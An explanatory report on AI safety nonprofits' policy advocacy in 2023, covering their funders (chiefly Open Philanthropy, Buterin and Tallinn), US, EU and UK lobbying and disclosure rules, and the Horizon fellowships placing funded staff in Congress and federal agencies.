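# AI safety nonprofits' policy advocacy in 2023 and who paid for it

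## Who the groups were and what the rules let them do

In 2023 a number of artificial intelligence (AI) safety nonprofits, organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from AI, became regular participants in policymaking in Washington, London and Brussels. They worried chiefly about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and about disasters that stop short of that. They relied mostly on philanthropic money, much of it from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

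Journalists, politicians and researchers who study the harms of AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud, said a few billionaires had bought outsized influence. The groups and their funders replied that they were supplying expertise governments lacked about a danger that many AI developers also took seriously. Part of the dispute is about what counts as lobbying, which the law defines more narrowly than most people would guess.

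### From ChatGPT to the AI Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks people with no technical background were using it to write essays and computer code. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. Governments were poorly prepared. The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use, which was hard to apply to a model that people could use for almost anything. The US Congress was not close to passing a comprehensive AI bill and had few staff who could explain how such models worked. The British government published a white paper favouring light regulation in March 2023, but by November it was hosting a summit on extreme risks.

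The main dates of the year:

- **22 March:** the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a Senate subcommittee and supports licensing.
- **30 May:** the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- **14 June:** the European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act.
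- **21 July:** seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **13 September:** Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opens the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with executives, researchers and advocates.
- **Mid-October:** Politico reports on AI policy fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funds.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
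- **1–2 November:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **8 December:** EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act.

### The organisations

Eleven organisations recur in the story. The sizes below are orders of magnitude, and bold type marks the groups that were new in 2023.

| Organisation | Main activity | Founded | Base | Size in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research institute | 2018, independent since 2021 | Oxford | Tens of staff |
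| **Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)** | Research institute | 2023 | Washington, largely remote | About ten staff |
| RAND | Think tank | 1948 | Santa Monica, California | Close to 2,000 staff |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | 2019 | Washington | Tens of staff |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Think tank | 2007 | Washington | Tens of staff |
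| Future of Life Institute | Campaigning and grants | 2014 | United States, with staff in Brussels | Tens of staff |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and campaigning | 2022 | San Francisco | Tens of staff |
| **Center for AI Policy** | Campaigning in Congress | 2023 | Washington | Fewer than ten staff |
| **ControlAI** | Campaigning | 2023 | London | Fewer than ten staff |
| **PauseAI** | Protest and grassroots campaigning | 2023 | Utrecht, Netherlands | Mostly volunteers |
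| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowship programme | 2022 | Washington | About ten staff, plus fellows |

The research institutes wrote papers on how governments might regulate advanced models, and they trained people who later took policy jobs. The campaign groups tried to win public or legislative support for particular measures. Horizon recruited people with technical knowledge and placed them in government offices and think tanks, but did neither policy research nor campaigning.

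RAND, CSET and CNAS accepted money for work on AI safety, but none of them is an AI safety nonprofit in the sense used above. All three work on national security, and RAND also works on subjects ranging from health care to schools. Counting them makes the network look much larger, since RAND alone employed more people than the other ten groups combined. Without them, the field is small and very young, with six of the remaining eight groups founded in 2022 or 2023.

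Many of the field's staff and donors came from effective altruism, a movement that the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. As Roytburg (2025) explains in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, some members later adopted "longtermism", the view that preventing existential catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or rogue AI should come before short-term causes. The donors she lists include Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations in the field, described the movement as "top down". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that it is more fragmented. Having the same donors does not by itself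 show that groups share a direction, and not all of them accept the effective altruism label. RAND and CNAS are older than the movement and present themselves as policy research institutions. Horizon received seed money from Open Philanthropy, and two of its leaders had worked at CSET, which the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* treats as a further tie to the movement. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". It also says that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

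### What American law counts as lobbying

Most of the American groups were charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, a charity may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). The Internal Revenue Service defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose a bill, or by urging the public to do so. This definition excludes educational work on public policy and attempts to influence executive branch decisions. A charity that pressed the White House over the wording of Biden's executive order would therefore not have been lobbying for tax purposes.

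The general limit is vague, since a charity loses its tax-exempt status only if lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities. Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical test instead, which the IRS describes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance starts at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes and falls in steps to 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year on those purposes can spend $400,000 on lobbying ($225,000 plus 5 per cent of the remaining $3.5 million). If it exceeds its allowance, it pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if its lobbying is excessive over four years.

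An organisation that wants to lobby without such a limit can use section 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare organisations. The IRS allows these organisations to make lobbying their only or primary activity, as long as the legislation they seek relates to their purpose. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts, so the usual arrangement is to pair a charity for research and education with a separate sister organisation for lobbying.

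Whether a group must register as a lobbyist depends on the Lobbying Disclosure Act, not on its tax status. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, a person is a lobbyist for an employer or client if the work is paid, includes more than one lobbying contact, and involves lobbying activities for at least 20 per cent of the person's time for that client over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include research and preparation done to support a lobbying contact. An organisation with such an employee must register within 45 days, unless its lobbying costs stay below a threshold. In 2023 the threshold was $14,000 a quarter for organisations with in-house lobbyists and $3,000 in income from a client for lobbying firms, the figures given in the law blog Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000*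 (2021). The thresholds next rose in 2025, to $16,000 and $3,500, according to the same blog's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

The official guidance gives an example of how a firm can lobby for a client without registering. One lawyer spends 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying and makes some of the lobbying contacts. Her colleague spends 25 per cent of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither meets the definition of a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays. The same test applies to a policy institute whose researchers each meet congressional staff occasionally. The Act also exempts testimony before a congressional committee.

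The law, unlike tax law, covers contacts with certain people in the executive branch, including the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the most senior agency officials, and political appointees in a class called Schedule C. It doesn't cover contacts with most career civil servants, so a nonprofit could hold a dozen meetings with career staff at the Commerce Department about reporting rules for AI developers without making one lobbying contact.

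Funders are even harder to identify. A registrant must name an outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying only if that organisation also actively helps plan, supervise or control the work. The guidance classes "merely donating" as a passive role. A foundation that funds an advocacy group but stays out of its strategy need not appear in the group's filings, so the federal lobbying database is a poor source for finding out who paid.

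### People in government on outside salaries

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies temporarily borrow staff from, and lend staff to, state or local governments, universities and some nonprofits. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* defines the eligible nonprofits as those with a principal function of providing advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency head can extend it by two more.

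OPM, the government's personnel office, explains how agencies can borrow nonprofit employees in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The borrowing agency certifies that the nonprofit qualifies, and the nonprofit can then use that certification across the government. The employee must have worked for the nonprofit in a career position for at least 90 days. The agency and the nonprofit negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. Conflict-of-interest law applies to the borrowed employee, including a ban on taking part in matters in which the nonprofit has a financial interest. An AI safety nonprofit's interest in a rule is usually about policy rather than money, so the ban suits it less well than it suits a defence contractor. Outsiders cannot easily check how agencies use the system, and OPM may struggle to as well. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that OPM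 lacked complete and accurate data for tracking it.

Press accounts often place fellows in Congress under the same Act. Examples include Lazzaro's (2023) Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and coverage in the Washington Examiner. The text of the law gives this reading little support. Its definition of a federal agency lists the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, among others, but no House or Senate office. Outside-funded fellows on Capitol Hill, whose salaries a nonprofit pays, are governed mainly by each chamber's ethics rules.

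House rules forbid private money or services for official business, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no "undue advantage to special interest groups". The member should not assign the fellow duties that benefit the sponsor directly or indirectly. The House does not ask anyone to report who the fellows are. In the Senate, the fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much, under a rule quoted in *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO has examined these reports, and its analyst Tim Stretton told a House committee, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, that about 14 per cent of 442 forms from 2016 to 2018 left out the source of the fellow's pay.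 Others named an intermediary. One fellow listed the American Association for the Advancement of Science, although the money came from an engineers' group, IEEE-USA.

The Senate's AI work in 2023 shows what these rules leave out of the lobbying record. Summarising Politico's report, Lazzaro wrote that Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue whose salary Open Philanthropy funded. If one of these fellows wrote a memo that changed a senator's mind about a bill, no lobbying filing would record it. Open Philanthropy would have contacted nobody in Congress, and the fellow's advice would count as internal staff work. The lobbying guidance treats anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" in a member's office as a covered official, so the fellow would be someone others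 lobby. The most likely trace would be a Senate form, which Stretton found the public could read only by visiting the records office in person. No such form would exist for the fellow whom Lazzaro places with the House Science Committee.

The absence of lobbying records also does not show whether such a fellow changed anything. Horizon says that the host office directs its fellows' work. Stretton told the Washington Examiner that it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Much depends on whether a funder that has a policy view but sells nothing "benefits" when the law changes in the way it wants, and the House manual does not settle this. POGO took the strict reading when it ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019, and had its fellows agree to avoid issues that could bring POGO any direct or indirect benefit.

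### The registers in Brussels and London

The EU's rules cover a much wider range of activities. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) applies the Transparency Register to any activity that aims to influence EU policy or law, such as research, position papers, open letters and conferences. Exemptions include spontaneous meetings and answers to an institution's specific request for data or expertise. Groups must register to get some kinds of access to the institutions. Those that do not represent commercial interests must publish their total budget and name every contributor who gave more than 10 per cent of it and more than €10,000. An American advocacy group with an office in Brussels may therefore have to name a major donor there whom its US lobbying filings omit.

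Britain's lobbying register would have covered almost none of this activity. It applies to consultant lobbyists, who communicate with government on behalf of paying clients. The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Guidance on registration and quarterly information returns* (2023) confirms that people who lobby for their own employer need not register, so a London campaign group with its own staff could meet ministers every week without registering. Under the same guidance, an employee on loan to a minister who works under the minister's direction has nothing to register. Even for consultants, only direct communication with ministers, permanent secretaries (the top civil servants in each department) and a few equivalent officials counts, so messages to a minister's special adviser do not count. Transparency International UK's *Post legislative review of Part 1 of the Lobbying Act 2014* (2025)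 concluded that lobbying "remains largely in the shadows", partly because the separate records of ministers' meetings are late and often uninformative.

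## Where the money came from

The donors behind an advocacy group seldom appear in American lobbying filings, so the best evidence comes from donors who publish their own grants. Open Philanthropy's online database gives the recipient, purpose and size of each grant, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, keeps a parallel list. Both file policy work and technical research under the same heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so a policy total depends on which grants one counts as policy work.

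### What Open Philanthropy paid for in 2023

The table below counts awards whose stated purpose was policy research, training for policy careers, or placing people in policy jobs. Most of the figures come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and the matching entries that Open Philanthropy published. The Horizon figure comes from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings. The GovAI figure comes from Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*; the foundation revised that figure in July 2024.

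| Recipient | Purpose | Date in 2023 | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Not itemised in the profile | Full year | $11,837,990 | Grantable |
| RAND | Emerging technology initiatives | October | $10,500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Emerging technology fellowships and research | April | $5,500,000 | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | General support | May | $3,000,000 | Good Ventures |
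| University of Pennsylvania | AI governance roundtables | September | $110,000 | Good Ventures |
| Legal Priorities Project | Summer research fellowship on law and AI | Mid-year | $75,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | | | **$31,022,990** | |

The $31 million total leaves out other policy awards from the year, which would raise it. Open Philanthropy also gave IAPS $2.9 million for salaries and running costs, according to its *AI Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support*, but that award may be from a different year. The total also includes RAND's grants for emerging technology in general, which paid for some work that had little to do with AI, so in that respect it is too high.

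RAND and Horizon received about 90 per cent of the money in the table. Neither ran public campaigns, and RAND is not an AI safety nonprofit. The three groups that did little except campaign (the Center for AI Policy, ControlAI and PauseAI) are not in the table. Open Philanthropy's policy money went mostly to training experts and placing them near officials, work that US law rarely counts as lobbying.

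A broader definition of policy work would raise the total to about $41 million. The largest addition would be the Center for AI Safety, which received $4.0 million in April and $1.9 million in October. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* describes the center's work as "research, field-building, and advocacy". Groups may spend general support as they like, so outsiders can't tell how much of it paid for advocacy. The broader total would also include $288,000 for the AI Safety Communications Centre and $3.9 million for MIT and AI Impacts, a small research group, to study where AI is heading. Open Philanthropy had classed earlier grants to both MIT and AI Impacts as wholly or partly governance work.

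Separate grants paid for technical research. The National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of computer science, received one of $5 million for a programme on making machine-learning systems safe. The Center for AI Safety received $1.4 million in February, on top of its general support. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes this grant as paying for philosophers' research, a workshop and competition prizes.

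Movement-building is harder to separate from policy because people who enter the field through it may later take policy jobs. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling what it considers the world's most pressing problems, received $4.25 million in October. The US arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, received $2.75 million in February, according to Good Ventures.

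*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, probably more than any other funder. That figure comes from grant databases and includes technical research, so it doesn't show how much went to policy advocacy.

AI policy was a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving. Its chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that its annual giving had grown to more than $750 million. The policy grants in the table amount to about 4 per cent of that. A single grant for vitamin A supplements in January 2023 was worth $67 million, more than twice the total of those policy grants.

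### How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

Open Philanthropy looks for causes that affect many people, that other donors neglect, and where money can plausibly help. It recommends grants to Moskovitz and Tuna, who make the final decision. Berger says the organisation is not a foundation and does not ultimately control the couple's money. At first, staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna. Staff later made many decisions on their own, but by early 2024 both donors had become more involved again. Berger expected their views to shape some decisions that staff would previously have made alone.

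Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written shortly before Joe Biden became president, sets out what the organisation hoped to achieve in policy. It opens with the story of a task force on nuclear proliferation that two other foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Ash Carter, later US defense secretary, presented the task force's findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the senators' bill, which paid for dismantling thousands of Soviet warheads.

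Open Philanthropy presented this as an inspiration for its own grants, but said it was not proposing arms control for AI. Influencing legislation was therefore an open aim from early on. Open Philanthropy defines AI governance work to include both research to find good ideas and "practice and influence", meaning efforts to get governments and companies to adopt them.

At that time it was unsure which ideas were good. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty", doubt about whether reaching a goal would help or harm, and uses a simple calculation to explain why it matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, or one for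 every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of doing nothing is 40 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is now only

$$0.4 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 20,$$

or one unit for every $50,000. A funder that thinks this way can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but it should be wary of paying for a campaign whose success might make things worse. Research and training looked safer, since trained people can change their minds about which rules they want.

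By 2023 Open Philanthropy's staff had firmer views. In a newsletter that year, Open Philanthropy announced that Luke Muehlhauser, its program officer for AI governance and policy, had published 12 tentative policy ideas for reducing existential risk. It also reported that Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, was taking three months' leave to research safety standards that might stop companies from deploying dangerous systems. These were individuals' proposals and did not require grantees to agree, but applicants could read what the person who assessed AI policy grants thought governments should do.

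### Ties to AI companies

Politico's October report also raised the question of the funders' own interests. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold it as the story of a billionaire couple "with connections to prominent AI companies", and the couple did have several such connections.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and stayed until 2021. Open Philanthropy later guessed that 35 to 90 per cent of the grant, or $10.5 million to $27 million, had supported AI governance work. Even the lower figure is at least as much as RAND's larger grant in 2023.

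The links to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, were more personal. Moskovitz was one of its first investors. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Muehlhauser sat on its board in 2023 while he led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance.

For a time, the budgets of many AI safety nonprofits depended indirectly on the share price of Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook and which builds large AI models. He has been selling his shares gradually, but Open Philanthropy's available assets halved during 2022, and Berger attributes much of that drop to the fall in Meta's share price.

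Open Philanthropy replies that these ties create no financial motive for its policy grants. The reply has some merit because Moskovitz and Tuna have pledged to give away most of their fortune, so a rise in Anthropic's value would mainly increase what they can donate. It is also hard to infer from their investment which rules they would favour, since strict safety requirements would cost Anthropic money but might cost smaller rivals more.

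The reply answers concerns about judgement less well, because judgement can be influenced without a payment. A program officer on a company's board will hear that company's view of regulation more often than its competitors' views, and a marriage can affect whom a person trusts. Berger wrote that it was good for people to ask hard questions about the incentives of everyone in the AI debate, including Open Philanthropy.

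### A windfall in Shiba Inu coins

The Future of Life Institute had a different benefactor, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent him half of its supply, hoping that his name would promote it. The coins were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin recalled in a post on X in March 2026 that he had expected the bubble to burst. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he hurried to exchange some of the coins and gave the proceeds to various causes. He then split the rest between the institute and CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India.

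The institute's share was worth about $665 million on paper. Because few people were trading the coin, Buterin thought the institute could sell its share for perhaps $10–25 million, but by his account it raised about $500 million. That is more than ten times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023, and the institute had only tens of staff.

Buterin says he made the gift based on a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning. In his view, the institute later turned to cultural and political campaigning instead. He wrote in a 2026 post that the donation did not mean he agreed with the institute's current approach. He argued that large, well-funded political campaigns can have "authoritarian and fragile" results even when nobody intends them. For example, governments might ban open-source models or choose one approved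 company to develop AI. He preferred to fund defensive technology and had recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems.

According to CryptoPotato's account of Buterin's post, the institute answered that circumstances had changed since 2021. It said that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) called for a different strategy, and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets.

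Buterin, who made the largest single gift, disapproves of how the institute has used its position, but he gave the coins outright and could not take them back. This dispute is hard to reconcile with the view that billionaires direct AI policy through the groups they fund. The institute's independence also left it with few people to answer to. It could pay for a campaign without persuading Open Philanthropy or anyone else that it was a good idea.

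### Jaan Tallinn and the collapse of FTX

Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* ranks the fund second to Open Philanthropy, with about $30 million for AI safety in 2023. The fund's grants are usually smaller, with a median of $100,000 against $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, and go to research groups as well as policy institutes. GovAI has received money from both funders. Like Moskovitz, Tallinn had a financial interest in the industry. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and had invested early in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

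In 2022, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund seemed about to become the field's third large donor. It opened in February and gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, according to the same estimate. FTX went bankrupt in November. Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them, and others had to return money they had received.

The loss of expected money was far greater. Berger admits that Open Philanthropy had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's forecast of future funding in those areas fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy had also stopped making new commitments in these areas and did not resume until early 2023, but it invited applications from grantees who had lost Future Fund money and funded some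 of them.

The change affected smaller funders too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects, raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Meanwhile, applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023 (Bergal 2023).

Much of what officials and journalists noticed from AI safety groups in Washington and London in 2023 depended on grants from earlier years rather than a sudden increase in funding. CSET, for instance, received its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2019. Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but Berger writes that it "hasn't increased much yet" in 2023, when the organisation mainly added staff.

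Critics often cite a figure of $1 billion. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using that much money from effective altruist billionaires to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

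The funding overview puts AI safety spending at $336 million for Open Philanthropy since 2017, $53 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and $32 million for the Future Fund. Buterin's $500 million gift brings the total to about $920 million. This total is a poor measure of political spending because it covers several years and much of the money paid for technical research. More than half of it is Buterin's gift, which the recipient can hold for years before spending.

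### What a few donors do to a field

The Center for AI Safety depended on Open Philanthropy, its largest known backer, which recommended $4.0 million for its general support in April 2023. In May the center published its statement on extinction risk, which made headlines around the world. Berger later listed the statement among the year's most important developments that Open Philanthropy had helped to bring about. In October Open Philanthropy made a final payment of $1.9 million. Its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes the payment as roughly one year's operating support, which left the center about a year to find other funding.

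The other funders are also less separate than a list of them suggests, so an organisation with four donors on its website may have only two independent sources of income. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which used to receive Open Philanthropy grants, was itself a funder in 2023. Its *2023 grants* lists the research group FAR AI, which Open Philanthropy also supported, among that year's recipients.

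A group can care what its funder thinks even if the funder gives it no instructions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) describes how a community comes to share ideas about what is worth knowing and how to find it out. It traces the field's central ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, then examines four ways these ideas develop and spread: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

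In 2023, Open Philanthropy funded career advice through 80,000 Hours, many research papers and prizes for work on AI safety, and gave the Forecasting Research Institute $150,000 for a project on AI forecasting. Because of this overlap in funding, agreement among a career adviser, a forecaster and a policy researcher is weaker evidence than it would be if they had come to the subject separately. The overlap doesn't make the resulting research wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to test whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

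In its defence, Open Philanthropy says its grantees disagree "profoundly" with one another. Paul Scharre of CNAS opposed the Biden administration's export controls on computer chips, while several researchers at CSET supported them. Andrew Lohn of CSET argued that growth in spending on computing power for AI was slowing and might soon level off. Researchers at Epoch, another grantee, expected it to keep rising steeply.

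Open Philanthropy also rewarded criticism of its own views. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* lists $225,000 in awards in August 2023, from a contest for essays that would change Open Philanthropy's mind about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute won one of the prizes for work that, Berger says, posed an especially strong challenge to the funder's thinking.

These examples are evidence against the charge that grantees repeat a script, but weaker evidence against the complaint about which subjects get funded. Researchers with a grant to study catastrophe spend their time on it whether they think the chance of one is low or high. Someone who would rather study how landlords use AI to screen tenants has to find another donor.

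A community that sets its own questions can have advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says the field escaped some of academia's baggage by building its own intellectual world, but suggests that it also lost some of academia's strengths. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when few other donors would pay to study a danger from machines that did not yet exist. It could persist because it had to convince only two people. Berger writes that when ChatGPT made AI a political subject, many of Open Philanthropy's grantees had been working on the issue for years and were ready to take part.

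Having so few people in charge of the money also caused delays. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of staff handling them only doubled. Berger concluded that he had hired too slowly and that Open Philanthropy had missed opportunities as concern about AI grew.

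## The Horizon fellowships in Congress and federal agencies

The fellowship that Politico reported on in October 2023 began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran it and later co-founded Horizon to take it over, had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before joining the team that launched CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the idea to hiring staff for CSET in 2019. He said many people who knew the technology well had no policy experience, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He looked for programmes that could train technical people in policy and found very few.

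### From application to placement

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* sets out the terms for fellows starting in 2023. Applicants sent a CV, short answers about their motives and an essay of up to 500 words. Most needed several years of professional experience and some expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology, but they did not need a background in policy. Outside advisers helped Open Philanthropy's staff assess the applications. Each finalist chose a track in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank.

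Training took about ten weeks, at seven to ten hours a week, so fellows could keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learned how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, and finished with a weekend in Washington. Fellows on the congressional track instead had three weeks of full-time training in Washington, run with a partner organisation.

Finalists then had to find a host. Horizon staff introduced them to hiring managers, commented on their applications and coached them for interviews, but the host decided whether to take them. Anyone on the think tank or executive track who had no offer after two months left the programme. All 15 finalists in the first year found a place.

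Placements lasted a year and could be extended for a second. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that a fellow could spend one year at a think tank and one in Congress, in either order. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000 and started with six months at a think tank. Open Philanthropy's terms included another $15,000 a year towards health care. Zwetsloot said he did not want low pay to put people off, but also did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

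A senator's office got a full-time specialist without spending its own budget. Open Philanthropy told applicants for the congressional track that they would research technology policy, brief members, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. These are the ordinary duties of a legislative aide, so influencing policy was part of the job.

### The first class and its successors' budget

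In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class, or about $191,000 per fellow. The money also covered running costs and grants to some host organisations. Open Philanthropy sponsored this class under its own name, although the Washington Examiner calls the money Horizon's seed funding.

According to the biographies that Open Philanthropy published, only two of the 15 fellows went to Congress, both to Senate offices, while ten joined think tanks and three joined federal agencies. Five worked on biosecurity. Three had worked for research groups concerned with existential or long-term risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others had studied present harms. One of these had researched algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology.

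Open Philanthropy then gave Horizon launch grants, and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 would have covered more than four years at that rate. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, but Horizon was still far from that in 2023. Granted AI, a database built from tax filings, lists only two other foundation gifts for the year, $125,000 from the Guardian of Angels Foundation and $10,000 from the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Chronicle also names the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter.

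It is hard to tell whether Horizon has since become less dependent. Grantable lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without their names appearing in the recipient's record. The money could have come from new supporters or from old ones giving through these funds.

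### What Politico alleged

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Besides the fellows with Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Lazzaro describes one who came directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had recently proposed licensing for AI developers. Others worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee, and the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State.

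Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules on what technology companies were already doing. Open Philanthropy had made the long-term effects of AI a priority, and it was paying people to advise the senators who would write the law. If those people shared its priorities, lawmakers might spend their limited time on hypothetical future systems, and AI companies would escape tighter rules on their current products. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies. Many of Politico's sources called this arrangement a conflict of interest.

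The argument does not require anyone to act in bad faith. A fellow who sincerely believes that advanced AI could kill everyone will raise the subject often, and a busy senator may hear less about discrimination or fraud as a result. The commercial part of the charge is weaker because it holds only if attention did shift this way and the shift helped the companies.

Tim Stretton of POGO told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits Blumenthal's fellow better than the programme as a whole. A foundation that sold no AI funded the programme. Three of the 15 people in the first class had worked for large technology companies (Google, Nvidia and Salesforce), and most of the others came from universities, research institutes or government work.

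Lazzaro also described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert, although in 2022 it had published the name, background and host of every fellow in its first class, along with the total cost. The list includes two of the congressional hosts in her account, Heinrich's office and the Senate Commerce Committee, which had both agreed to take fellows before ChatGPT came out. Still, a lobbyist or reporter reading a memo from a senator's office would have had no reason to suspect that a foundation had paid its author.

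### Horizon's replies

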